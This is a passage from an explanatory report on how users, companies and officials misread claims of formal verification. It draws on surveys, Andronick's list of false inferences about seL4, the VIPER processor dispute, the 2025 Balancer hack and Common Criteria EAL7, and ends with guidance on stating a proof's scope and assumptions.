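For the survey, Carreira and colleagues dropped the term "formally verified" and its explanation. They recruited 200 people, with an average age of 26, through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. Participants read a short description of password managers and then rated whether each of seven factors would make them more willing to use one. One factor was being "mathematically correct", described as having features "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof". The results therefore show how people respond to that description, which may differ from how they respond to the words "formally verified".

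Of the 200 participants, 173 (86.5%) agreed that mathematical correctness would make them more willing to use a password manager. Only ease of use scored higher, by one participant. A familiar and trustworthy company scored 81.5%, and a low price came last with 69%. The researchers also invented a certifying body, the "Password Manager Security Group", to test whether people would agree to anything that sounded good. It scored 76.5%. Participants had no reason to doubt that the group existed, but their answers show that people can value an assurance without knowing anything about its basis. Scores differed significantly across the seven factors overall, but most pairs of factors did not differ significantly.

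When participants gave their reasons, sixty-seven mentioned mathematics, including one who wrote that "mathematics doesn't lie". More than half mentioned security, and some expected the product to create stronger passwords.

The researchers then described eight failures and asked whether each would make the participant stop using a password manager.

| Failure | Would stop using it |
|---|---|
| An attacker reads the whole vault without the primary password | 96.0% |
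| Generated passwords share a pattern, and an attacker guesses one | 92.5% |
| An attacker learns the primary password | 86.5% |
| A copied password stays on the clipboard, and an attacker obtains it | 83.0% |
| The autofill feature exposes a password to an attacker | 79.0% |
| The backup turns out to be incomplete (two versions) | 76.0% and 70.5% |
| A generated password lacks the digits the user asked for | 54.5% |

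Carreira and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritize verifying the vault. They also called the unpredictability of generated passwords the least important feature, but this is probably a mistake, because it contradicts both their figures and their statistical comparisons between the failures. The failure that mattered least was a generator that ignored the user's request for digits.

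The ranking is also only indirect evidence of what people want verified, because the question was about which failures would drive them away. An attacker obtains passwords in the five highest-ranked failures, but nobody does in the other three, so participants may have been judging the harm in each story rather than the feature. A proof also might not prevent the harm. The story about the primary password does not explain how the attacker learned it, and no proof about the software would have helped if somebody watched the user type it.

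Carreira and colleagues advise developers to explain what verification means in practice and to find out which features users care about. They also warn against overstating what verification does, because a verified product is not necessarily secure and people who feel misled may lose trust in it. Their own survey wording is hard to reconcile with that advice, because it describes the product's features in general as having the trustworthiness of a proof, whereas developers usually verify only some of them.

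### Do people overestimate what is protected?

In the April 2026 thesis proposal, Carreira draws two stronger conclusions from the same data. One is that describing a password manager as "mathematically correct" significantly increases people's willingness to adopt it. The other is that people given this description "consistently over-attribute the scope of the guarantee", taking it as a general promise of security.

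The survey can't establish the effect on willingness because it had no control group. All 200 participants rated the same seven factors, and nobody rated a password manager without the description. Participants also predicted their own willingness, which is not the same as installing the product. Elsewhere in the proposal, Carreira writes more cautiously that willingness "seemed to increase".

The evidence for over-attribution is weaker still. More than half of the participants mentioned security, but the researchers never told them which parts were verified, so they had no stated scope to exceed. If someone reads that a security product's features are as trustworthy as a mathematical proof and concludes that the product is more secure, they have understood the sentence correctly. The best evidence comes from three interviewees who thought that everything was verified, but they had seen an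 icon for formal verification, not the phrase "mathematically correct". Carreira's claim is plausible, but the 2025 data do not show that the phrase causes the mistake or how often people make it.

A larger study of a different technology did measure such mistakes. McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, tested explanations of trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer's hardware, on 966 people. In the first of two surveys, participants correctly answered 86.5% of true-or-false questions about what the technology protects, but only 71.5% of those about the limits of that protection. Random guessing would score 50%, so if everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, participants knew about 73% of the answers on protection and 43% of those on limits. Part of the gap may be because people could often find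 the answers about protection in the explanation but had to work out the limits for themselves.

McCall and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, and which explanation people saw had little effect on their willingness to use the technology. Many participants worried about things the technology could not prevent, such as researchers misusing data they were allowed to see. This is a reason to doubt that describing formal verification better would increase adoption much.

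### The planned experiment

Carreira's proposed experiment would test the same questions for formal verification. Each participant would read about a verified product, with one of four descriptions:

- **E0:** the software is formally verified, with no explanation.
- **E1:** the software is "mathematically correct", as in the 2025 survey.
- **E2:** these particular components are verified, and these are the properties they satisfy.
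- **E3:** the same as E2, with a statement of what the verification does not cover.

The products are a password manager, a messaging app, an AI financial assistant and an app for sharing medical data. Participants would rate how willing they are to use each product and how safe it seems, and answer 10 to 12 true-or-false questions about what the verification guarantees.

The questions distinguish two kinds of mistake. Suppose a developer has proved that a password generator always produces passwords of the requested length. Someone who concludes that the vault is verified too makes what Carreira calls a component-scope error. Someone who concludes that nobody can guess the passwords makes a property-scope error, because a password of twelve identical letters can also have the requested length.

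Condition E0 would be the first large-scale measurement of what people understand by the words "formally verified" alone. But all four descriptions say that the product has been verified or proved correct in some sense, so the experiment could not show whether such a claim makes people more willing to use a product than no claim at all. If people do better on the questions about limits after reading E3, they may just be remembering the answers it gave them. Carreira planned to collect the data in July and August 2026 and write up the study by the end of the year, and had apparently published no results by early December.

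### "Unhackable" and the fine print

Murray and van Oorschot searched the web to see how people commonly interpret seL4's proofs. On 19 February 2018, Google reported more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "bug free". Yet the second result in a search for "seL4 proofs" was a page explaining why the proofs don't guarantee any of these things.

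The count shows only that the words appeared on the same pages. It would include a page arguing that seL4 is not unhackable, and a page that mentions seL4 but calls some other product bug free. Google's totals are also rough estimates. Even an accurate count of false claims about seL4 would not measure how many people believe them.

Murray and van Oorschot do not think the popular interpretation is unfair, because the words "proof" and "theorem" have historically implied complete certainty. Specialists can add to the confusion. One paper about seL4 described its results both as "guarantees" and as "not an iron-clad" statement about security. Both descriptions are accurate if the reader understands that the guarantees depend on assumptions.

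A proof's list of assumptions has been compared to the fine print of an insurance policy. A customer who hasn't read the exclusions may discover after a disaster that the policy doesn't cover it, and a proof is little help against an attack that violates one of its assumptions. But reading the list is not enough for most users of verified software. A homeowner can usually find out whether a house is on a flood plain, whereas few people can check whether a processor matches its specification. Developers may also leave an assumption out of the list, and then even experts can miss it.

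### Engineers and students

People with some training also expect a lot from formal verification. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, all with some background in formal methods. Asked whether formal verification makes systems safer, 34% answered "definitely", 37% "very probably" and 15% "probably".

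The one engineer who answered "definitely not" argued that reliability differs from safety, and that not every software error is dangerous. Another wrote that verification "cannot ensure safety, it can just contribute". The nine participants who had never done safety work all answered at least "probably", while the five most doubtful had each done such work for a year or more. These groups are too small to show that experience causes doubt.

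Formal notation was hard to some degree for 44% of the same engineers, including five of the eleven who rated themselves experts. One of these experts warned that with some formulas "you just think you understood correctly what they mean". The sample came from one company's mailing lists and personal referrals, so it can't represent engineers in general. The question was also about the benefits of using formal verification, so the answers don't show what these engineers would think the label covers on a finished product.

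The closest evidence on how people respond to a "verified" mark comes from mathematics students. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 students using a tool that translates a written proof into Lean, checks each step and marks it green if the check succeeds. When the tool marked a whole proof as verified, students who had doubted the proof did not immediately become more confident. Their confidence grew as they confirmed that the tool's version of each step matched what they had meant, which is the right thing to check.

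Students were less careful while they were still working. They paid more attention to steps with error messages than to green ones, and usually checked the green ones only when they were about to submit. One student discovered that a green step was trivially true because both sides of the equation reduced to 0. The tool also marks every assumption green, since students can assume anything, so a green mark does not always mean that Lean has proved something.

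Twenty of the 23 students said it was useful to know that Lean code was behind the feedback, although reading the code told them nothing they needed. Many of them were studying computer science or mathematics, and Guo and colleagues think this group may have been more inclined than most people to trust the results.

In *Verified, not generated* (2026), university students relied on a "verified" label on AI-written study materials instead of checking the materials themselves. They trusted the expert who had done the checking, whom they knew from tutorials. Users of verified software, by contrast, rarely know who wrote the specification or reviewed the assumptions.

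### What nobody has measured

Nobody has surveyed a representative sample of the public about what they take "formally verified" to mean. There has also been no randomized experiment to test whether adding the label to a product changes people's choices. Researchers haven't compared the label with familiar ones such as "independently tested" either, so nobody knows whether it misleads people more.

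There is no evidence about behaviour after the choice either. De Millo and colleagues worried in 1979 that programmers who saw the message "VERIFIED" would leave out safeguards. Similarly, password manager users might stop keeping backups or ignore security updates because the product is verified, but no researcher has yet looked for that.

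## How do buyers and officials misread the label?

Unlike most users of a password manager, companies and governments can pay experts to read a proof's assumptions. They have still misread the label, and some of their mistakes were expensive.

### Four false inferences

In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* (2022), June Andronick, who was on the team that first verified seL4, lists four conclusions that people wrongly draw from the word "verified".

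seL4 exists in both verified and unverified configurations, so depending on the processor and build options a developer chooses, the kernel may not have a complete proof. Some people miss this and assume that anybody who has downloaded seL4 has a verified kernel.

Others build a system on a verified seL4 configuration and conclude that the whole system is verified and keeps its parts isolated. But seL4 enforces whatever access rules the developer gives it. Suppose a payment terminal keeps a secret key in one component and runs untrusted display software in another. If the start-up code mistakenly gives the display software access to the key's memory, the kernel will correctly let it read the key. Even with the right rules, the component that holds the key could send it to the display software by mistake. Andronick therefore tells developers to get the design and start-up right, and to verify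 the critical components as well.

A third belief is that verified software has no bugs. Andronick answers that proofs have assumptions and a limited scope. The seL4 crash of July 2026 affected verified configurations because one of those assumptions was false.

Finally, people who know what "verified" means for seL4 may expect it to mean the same for other products. Andronick compares claims by the strength of the property, from "no division by 0" up to full functional correctness, and by the distance between the model and the real machine. Two suppliers can both truthfully call their products verified and still differ widely on both measures. This warning is also good publicity for seL4, which does well on both. Andronick says seL4 has proofs "down to binary", but they reach the binary only on some processor architectures.

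### VIPER

VIPER, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability, was a 32-bit microprocessor of the 1980s. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed it at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory. They intended it for aircraft, nuclear power stations and other systems whose failure could kill people, so they kept the design simple and made the chip halt whenever it detected an error.

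The designers described VIPER at four levels of detail and planned to connect the descriptions by proof. By 1989 some of these connections had been proved much more fully than others.

| Description | Contents | Connection to a more abstract description |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | The effect of each instruction on memory and registers | None needed |
| Major-state machine | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Machine-checked proof |
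| Block model | The main components, such as the arithmetic unit, and the links between them | Unfinished proof |
| Gate level | The logic gates from which a manufacturer makes the chip | Simulation and informal checks |

The promotion of VIPER began before anybody had finished the proofs. In a 1987 paper, Cullyer and Pygott stated that RSRE had used formal methods to prove that the gate-level design matched the top-level specification. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie notes that they also made clear that part of the proof was still under construction. That qualification soon disappeared. RSRE's director called VIPER "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design", and the technical press reported that mathematics had shown it to be free of design faults. In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that critical defence equipment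 would probably use VIPER from the early 1990s (Hansard 1988).

RSRE had hired the University of Cambridge to check the upper levels by machine, and Avra Cohn did the work. The first proof, which connected the top two descriptions, took six months and more than a million inference steps. Cullyer had already proved the same connection by hand in three weeks. Cohn's proof exposed errors that Cullyer had missed. In one, the major-state machine checked the legality of the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched.

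The chips did not have these errors. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn thought the manufacturers had probably worked from different documents. This was lucky, but it also made a proof about the descriptions weaker evidence about the chips. The first proof was also limited because both descriptions used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, and the proof never had to evaluate it. If that expression had given the wrong answer for 2 + 2, the proof would still have succeeded.

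The second proof was supposed to cover arithmetic. Cohn derived what every instruction does in the block model, in more than seven million steps, but did not prove that the results match the top level. For addition, the missing step was to show that keeping the lowest 32 bits of a 34-bit sum, as the top level does, gives the same answer as keeping the lowest 32 bits of a 33-bit sum, as the block model does. It does, because extra digits at the front of a number can't change the digits behind them, but the match was much less obvious for other instructions. Finishing the proof would have required a library of theorems about strings of bits, which nobody had written, and Cohn did not think the research justified the effort.

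Even a complete proof would have left out some of VIPER's safety features. The real chip halts if the memory takes too long to respond, but the top-level specification doesn't represent time, so it can't describe this. The specification also leaves out what happens when an operator resets the chip.

Cohn wrote that one advertisement's claim of a proof for the gate-level design could be called false, depending on what "proven" means. Cohn added that the results could be "catastrophic" if people took such statements as assurance that the design could not fail.

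NASA commissioned a second opinion from the company Computational Logic. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". They accepted that RSRE had verified it in the traditional engineering sense, by extensive simulation and informal checks. Computational Logic was a possible rival, since it was developing its own verified processor, but Cullyer, who had left RSRE by then, wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margin of a draft. In a foreword to the published report, Kershaw conceded that the proof was incomplete but said RSRE was still confident that the design was correct.

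### The lawsuit

In January 1988 Charter Technologies, a small English company, obtained a licence to sell VIPER's software tools. Its first civilian customer was Teknis, which was building a control system for Australian railway crossings. In July 1990 Teknis threatened to sue both the ministry and Charter for misrepresentation, according to a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) passed on to other researchers in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. Cohn had delivered the critical findings to RSRE in May 1988, but Charter said it had not seen them until mid-1989. The ministry called the dispute "a matter of interpretation of the words used".

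Charter sued the ministry in January 1991, alleging that the ministry had negligently misrepresented what the chip could do and how large its market was. Charter claimed that it had wasted money, staff and time because nobody had proved the design. The ministry denied the claims and required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for legal costs. Charter stopped trading on 2 May, dropped the case and went into voluntary liquidation in June. Its managing director, Digby Dyke, blamed the losses on VIPER and the ministry's refusal to renew other contracts, according to an article in *The Independent* reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991).

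No court therefore decided whether the claim was false. MacKenzie points out that judges would have had to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof. Most published mathematics isn't formal in Cohn's sense, so the ministry could have argued that careful informal reasoning also counts as proof. But even an informal proof has to cover every case, and Brock and Hunt found no proof that the gate-level checks had done so.

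Charter promoted VIPER as well as buying it. Brock and Hunt record that in 1988 Dyke advertised seminars about VIPER, claiming that no earlier processor on the market had "a proof that the chip conforms" to a formal specification. Companies often repeat to their own customers the supplier's claims they rely on, and Charter may have fully believed this one.

It is also unclear how much of Charter's loss was due to the missing proof. Nobody had found a fault in the chips. Many engineers thought VIPER was too slow and simple and preferred processors whose bugs they already knew. Government policy also prevented the ministry from requiring its contractors to use VIPER.

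On 23 May 1991 a defence minister, Kenneth Carlisle, told Parliament that there was "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved in a formal mathematical sense (Hansard (1991)). He added that RSRE had verified it "by the best methods available" and that nobody had found errors in the design. His statements made the objection sound like a disagreement about definitions, although Cohn and the NASA reviewers had identified specific unproved steps. Carlisle also confirmed that none of the ministry's safety-critical computer systems used VIPER.

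### Balancer

Balancer is a set of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and control money there. People deposit cryptocurrencies in shared pools and receive pool tokens, which work like shares. Others use the pools to exchange one currency for another. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from pools in the second version of Balancer. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) gave an early estimate of about $128 million. People who intervened recovered some of the money later.

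Certora, a company that sells formal verification, had examined these pools three years earlier. *Stable Pool* (2022) reports that Certora's tool proved the contracts "correct with respect to the formal rules" that Certora and Balancer had written. The proof covered only those rules, which a reader who stops at "correct" will miss. Balancer was cautious too. Its *Bug Bounty* page lists Certora's work as one of several "full audits", and its code repository carries the warning "Audits are not a guarantee of correctness". Balancer's case is therefore an example of a narrow proof rather than false advertising.

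Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) gives the two properties that it had proved:

- All users' pool tokens together never exceed the total number of tokens that exist.
- Nobody can create new pool tokens unless the pool's assets increase.

The attackers used a rounding error in the function that converts amounts of different currencies to a common scale. Suppose the function multiplies one currency by 1.2. Someone who takes out 9 of the smallest units should pay for 10.8, but the function rounds down, so the pool charges for 10, which is about 7% too little. On a withdrawal of 1,000,000,009 units, the error is still 0.8, out of about 1.2 billion. Balancer's programmers had noticed the rounding and written in a comment that they expected its impact to be "minimal".

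They were right about ordinary trades. The attackers made the error matter by first nearly emptying a pool. To do this they used pool tokens they didn't yet have, which Balancer allowed as long as they settled the debt by the end of the transaction. They then made many tiny trades, each of which left the pool slightly short. Rekt's *Balancer*, from a publication that covers cryptocurrency thefts, counts more than 65 such trades in a single transaction. These trades lowered the price of pool tokens, so the attackers could repay what they owed and keep the difference.

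Neither of the proved properties rules this out. Suppose a pool has 100 tokens and assets worth 100 coins, and underpriced trades drain 40 coins from it. The users still have all 100 tokens, so the first property holds. Nobody has created a token, so the second holds too. But each token is now worth 0.6 coins instead of 1.

Certora's own summary makes these properties sound stronger than they are, stating that they ensured users' balances "always reflected actual underlying assets held by the pool". In the example, the balances stay the same while the assets shrink. Rekt goes further and reports a proof that the supply of pool tokens could not exceed total assets. The first property concerns only bookkeeping; it compares users' balances with the token supply and does not mention assets.

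The model was also too simple, because Certora had replaced some of the pool's arithmetic with an abstraction to make the proofs easier. Certora acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors that add up. It now names two properties that would have caught the flaw: exchanging one currency for another and back must never make a profit, and no operation may lower the value of a pool token. Both come much closer to what depositors want. But proving either would have required modelling the exact rounding, and Certora's tool may not have been able to do that in 2022. For Balancer's third version, which the attack did not affect, Certora proved the first property only for simplified pools and used tests where the arithmetic was too complex to prove.

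Audits by two other firms on Balancer's list also did not prevent the attack. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, explain that its audits covered versions of the code that predated the flaw. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that the firm found the same kind of rounding problem in a related type of pool in 2021, but could not determine whether it was exploitable. The firm's 2022 review of the vulnerable pools explicitly excluded the library containing the relevant mathematics. An investor who counted the names on the list would have overestimated how well the pools were protected.

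In March 2026 Balancer Labs, the company behind the project, announced that it was closing, although the contracts would keep running (The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026)).

### What an EAL7 certificate covers

Many governments rely on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A laboratory examines the product, and a national authority issues a certificate. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the supplier's claims more thoroughly, not that the claims were more ambitious.

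The official title of EAL7 is "formally verified design and tested". The developer must formally describe the product's security policy, interfaces and main subsystems, and prove that these descriptions agree. The more detailed design can use a structured notation that is not fully mathematical. Evaluators compare the source code with the design by inspection and testing.

EAL7 does not require a proof about the source code or the program that runs, so seL4's proofs about its C code go further in this respect. But EAL7 requires things that no proof provides, such as break-in attempts by skilled evaluators and checks on how the developer builds and delivers the product.

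A certificate applies to a particular version of the product in a particular configuration. The evaluators judge it against a document called the security target, which lists the threats, the security functions and the assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as that its administrators are trustworthy. Data diodes, which let data through in one direction only, are among the few products to have reached EAL7. Their certificates support the claim that nothing can leak back through the diode, but are not evidence that the incoming files are free of viruses. A buyer can't tell from "EAL7" alone which security claims the evaluators examined, and they may never have examined a later version of the product.

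### How officials describe formal methods

*Back to the Building Blocks*, a February 2024 report from the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, urged programmers to adopt languages that prevent memory errors and also recommended formal methods. It said mathematical techniques can demonstrate that software is correct, if correct means able to "meet a specific security requirement". Such a demonstration is only as good as the requirement. It also depends on the model of the machine, the unproved components and the proof checker, which the report's definition leaves out.

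The same report advised developers to choose "provably secure software libraries", because these are "less likely to contain vulnerabilities". The second phrase is accurate, and makes a much weaker claim than the first. A developer who followed the advice would still need to find out which parts of the library the proofs cover, which was difficult for libcrux's users.

Rob McHenry of DARPA made a less qualified claim in 2025, arguing that formal methods combined with AI language models could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure. The quotation comes from *AI is making software harder to secure* by Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification and may have left out limits McHenry mentioned. As quoted, he allows for a few exceptions but doesn't say where they would be. Balancer's rounding error was a software vulnerability in code that had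 been analyzed with a prover, and making proofs easier to produce would not have removed it unless somebody had thought to state the right property.

Formal guarantees proposed for AI systems are also conditional. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components: a world model, which is a mathematical account of how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee therefore depends on the world model, and one that covers people and institutions would be far harder to get right than a model of a processor. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded work on this idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which aimed for quantitative guarantees like those people expect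 of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The agency mentioned the need for world models, but the comparison could still mislead, because confidence in aircraft also comes from decades of flights and accident investigations, and no such record exists for the AI systems in question.

### Why the conditions get lost

Companies use the label to distinguish their products. Andronick calls verification seL4's "key differentiator", and VIPER's promoters emphasized that it was the first of its kind. Stating a proof's conditions weakens that message. The blockchain company StarkWare writes in *Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool* (2026) that formal verification proves that a system "absolutely meets its specification". "Absolutely" adds nothing to the theorem, but it may make readers less likely to ask about the specification. StarkWare did publish the complete Lean proofs, so a customer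 with the right skills can check what they cover.

A company with a launch date also has a reason to prove what it can in the time and leave harder properties for later. In October 2022, a month after Certora's report on the pools, Certora and Balancer launched a programme for other projects that build on Balancer. It offered two weeks of manual code review, which may be enough to find some serious bugs, and $10,000 of credit for Certora's prover. Balancer said this would strengthen the code and streamline "the go-to-market process". The problem was worse for RSRE, because VIPER chips were already on sale when Cohn began work on the block model.

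Regulations can also create demand for the label. In 1986 a British government advisory council suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be compulsory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people. A purchasing rule might require "formally verified" software without saying which property must be proved. One supplier could then spend two weeks proving that its program never divides by zero, while another spends two years proving full functional correctness. Both would comply and the first could charge less, so the rule would discourage the stronger proof unless buyers could tell the two apart. EAL7 is better here because it specifies which documents and proofs the developer must supply.

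A label may also help people defend themselves if something goes wrong. A supplier can argue that it took more care than its competitors, and an official can point out that the department bought a certified product. They can make these arguments even if the proof didn't cover the part that failed. Suppliers are more careful when asked to accept liability. Common Criteria certificates include a notice that they are neither an endorsement nor a warranty. In 1991 the MP Tam Dalyell asked whether the Ministry of Defence would take full responsibility for deaths or injuries caused by VIPER design errors in the Ministry's own systems. Carlisle replied that VIPER was the best processor design available for safety-critical work, but that responsibility would depend on "the relevant legal considerations".

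The people who do the proofs face some of the same pressures, since their funding often depends on the companies and agencies that want the label. MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, urged specialists to resist commercial and regulatory temptations to claim certainty. Andronick gives them a reason to resist, warning that inappropriate claims will damage seL4's reputation. The project would suffer even if the claims came from a company that had only downloaded the kernel.

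## How can a claim be worded so that its limits show?

A reader can judge a claim of formal verification if it contains seven items, and some projects already publish most of them.

1. The property, in plain words. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, which proves properties of the small programs that engineers write to fuzz a library. The claim is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions. It covers only the library calls that the program makes.
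2. The exact version and configuration. For the proofs about its cryptographic library, AWS lists the processor types, compiler versions and build settings.
3. The verification boundary. The developers of mlkem-native, an implementation of ML-KEM in C and assembly, have proofs that the C code has no memory errors. They state that they have no machine-checked proof that it computes the right answer.
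4. The assumptions, and who must keep them true. Some functions in s2n-bignum, Amazon's library of arithmetic routines for cryptography, require inputs within a certain range. Its documentation makes the calling program responsible for this.
5. The axioms and checkers. For a Lean proof, these are the output of `#print axioms` and the strictest check the proof has passed. a16z crypto's *Reading a machine theorem* also lists the hardware and operating system that run the checker, which are easy to forget.
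6. Whether the proofs run again on every change. If the developers skip slow proofs, the claim should name them.
7. What the supplier tested instead of proving. mlkem-native's developers have not proved that their C code avoids timing leaks, so they test for leaks with many compilers and settings.

A claim can state many of its limits briefly. In a conference talk about two algorithms in s2n-bignum, AWS (2024) said on one slide that running the exact bytes of the code on an Arm64 or x86-64 processor gives the same result as the mathematical specification. Three assumptions followed: the processor model matches real processors, the specification is correct and the proof assistant is sound. The slide omits the caller's duties, which are in the full documentation.

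A claim can also prevent a likely misreading by briefly naming what was not proved. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system wrote the internal specifications and proofs for a widely used library in 11.4 hours, for $466.99. Its conclusion says the result is functional correctness, "not constant-time execution or side-channel resistance". As proofs become this cheap, more suppliers will be able to call their products verified, so stating such exclusions will matter more.

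### Existing practice

Kobeissi proposes ways to close the gap between what projects claim and what they have proved. Red Sky Alliance lists four:

- Publish a machine-readable record of the modules, properties and processors for which the proofs are complete.
- Run every proof on every change, and flag slow proofs instead of skipping them.
- Make the programs that construct proofs fail if the checker is not checking fully.
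- State limitations as prominently as capabilities.

Only the last of these is about wording, but the others make accurate wording possible. Cryspen's status table contradicted both a comment in the source file and the build settings, and nothing kept them consistent. A record generated by the build would avoid that problem. The physicist Max Tegmark has presented VeriLib, a site meant to show which functions have specifications, which proofs succeed and which still use "sorry". Its projects include Signal's post-quantum ratchet.

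An automatic record can still miss a function that nobody specified, and mlkem-native's developers acknowledge that they have no automatic check for this. Rerunning proofs also takes time. According to s2n-bignum's documentation, its proofs may be too slow for routine builds in projects that reuse its code.

Kobeissi also describes an audit that outsiders can do with ordinary text-search tools. The auditor finds the code that the proofs exclude, compares the specification with the published standard, confirms that the solver receives the proofs, and compares the public claims with the build settings. An engineer with little knowledge of F* could probably do most of this, but comparing the specification with the standard takes someone who understands the cryptography.

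Cryspen's wording has varied as much by place as by date. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, January 2024) describes proofs that "our code" is functionally correct and free of sudden stops. The page for version 0.0.4 of Cryspen's *libcrux* has the tagline "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library". Below it, a more careful description distinguishes between code generated from HACL* and Rust code verified with hax, and warns that the library is a pre-release.

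The February 2026 article in which Bhargavan announced a revision of this documentation is more precise than the tagline. It gives no guarantee that compiled programs resist side channels, and says Cryspen tests on only a few mainstream platforms.

Both the earlier and later versions of the Cryspen page give each package one of three badges, for mostly unverified code, code from HACL* or code verified with hax. The hax badge means that "most (or all)" of the package's default code is verified, so a developer can't tell from it whether a particular function is. Both versions also warn that the top-level functions that give access to HACL* code may be unverified. They helpfully refer readers to more detailed notes and invite them to contact Cryspen with questions, but a buyer comparing several products needs the answers in writing.

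Amazon's documentation is more exact. It states that "only a subset of algorithms are formally verified, and only for certain platforms", and its table has nine rows and refers to 25 defined caveats. One row is about AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method. The row's title doesn't show that the proof excludes calls that supply additional data, which the method authenticates but does not encrypt. TLS supplies such data with every record it encrypts, so the proof doesn't apply to ordinary web traffic.

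The row for ECDSA signatures lists 13 caveats, two of which the list does not define. A later copy, Ecosyste.ms' *awslabs/aws-lc-verification*, hides four of the nine rows, including this one, without giving a reason. The library's main AWS page has also named ECDSA among the verified algorithms. A claim therefore needs a date, and a supplier that publishes it in two places has to update both.

s2n-bignum's documentation instead groups 11 risks by where they arise: between the specification and what users need, between the model and the real system, in the proof tools, and in the programs that call the library. It gives a mitigation for each risk and puts planned work in italics, so readers don't mistake it for finished work. One entry explains that a proof of the right answer does not rule out reading memory outside the inputs, because the processor model treats all memory as readable. The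 developers therefore wrote separate memory-safety proofs for the functions that Amazon's main cryptographic library uses.

Another entry identifies the exact bytes that the proofs cover. s2n-bignum's proofs cover the machine code from its own build, but other projects often assemble the source again. mlkem-native's developers have seen assemblers swap an instruction's inputs to save space. The swap may be harmless, but the bytes that run are then different from the ones the proof covers.

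### Where a proof fits in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, secure or otherwise fit for use. It breaks that overall claim into smaller claims until evidence such as a proof, a test report or an inspection can support each one.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a strict version of this method. The smaller claims should together imply the larger one, whereas in many assurance cases they only make it likely. Requiring implication makes a missing assumption easier to notice.

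Suppose a company wants to use lean-zip for its backups. Its main claim is that restoring a backup returns the files people saved.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| For data under one gibibyte, the Lean decompressor reverses the Lean compressor | The Lean proof |
| The compiled program does what the Lean code describes | Fuzzing, other tests, and the record of Lean's compiler and runtime |
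| The backup software splits files into small enough blocks, calls the right functions and reassembles the results | Code inspection and tests |
| The disks return the compressed data unchanged | Checksums and trial restorations |

The proof supports only the first row. The main claim also depends on the second row, because a fault in the runtime could corrupt the data even if the proof is correct.

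Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. One is that the backup software might call Zlib.compress, which uses the C library the theorem does not cover. An engineer can remove this doubt by checking the code. Another is that an undiscovered runtime fault might corrupt data. Nobody can rule that out, so the company must decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished case to be "indefeasible", meaning no credible new information would change the judgement.

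Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argued that no single measurement can express confidence in an assurance case. They later assessed cases from four perspectives: whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, how well the case withstands challenges, and what risks remain.

The US nuclear regulator has explored a similar approach. SoS-VO's *Assuring Transformative Technologies* describes HARDENS, a research project that applied formal verification to a reactor protection system. In the longer term, the regulator wants to know whether such methods could provide enough assurance without a second system of a different design. A proof that the software meets its specification isn't enough to settle this, because a backup of a different design may also protect against mistakes in the specification.

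The supplier often writes the assurance case, and may choose claims that suit the evidence it already has. To address this in software written by AI agents, *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes a "Verification Contract" that somebody approves before any code exists. In its example, the requirement is that users can read only their own documents. The contract turns this into testable guarantees that cover search and export as well as direct requests, and states what evidence each guarantee needs. The final report lists what is verified and what is not, so readers can see if the builder left out a hard property, provided the contract included that property.

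### One claim for three readers

"This compression library is formally verified" contains almost none of the seven items. For lean-zip, an engineer could use something like this:

> For every byte array smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes and every compression level, `ZlibDecode.decompressSingle` restores the exact input of `ZlibEncode.compress`. Lean's kernel has accepted the proof. The proof does not cover `Zlib.compress`, which calls the C library, or the ZIP archive parser. It sets no limit on output size, running time or memory use. Relying on the result also means trusting Lean's compiler and runtime, and a C compiler. Lean 4.29.1 and later, and 4.28 releases with the same fix, avoid a buffer overflow present in older runtimes. The sizes recorded in untrusted ZIP files need to be checked before the files are passed to the parser. In April 2026, about 106 million fuzzing runs found no memory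 faults in the compiled Lean code, but found the runtime overflow and a way to crash the parser.

The supplier would still have to add lean-zip's release number, the axioms behind the theorem and whether the proofs run again on every change.

A buyer needs to know what the proof means for the business:

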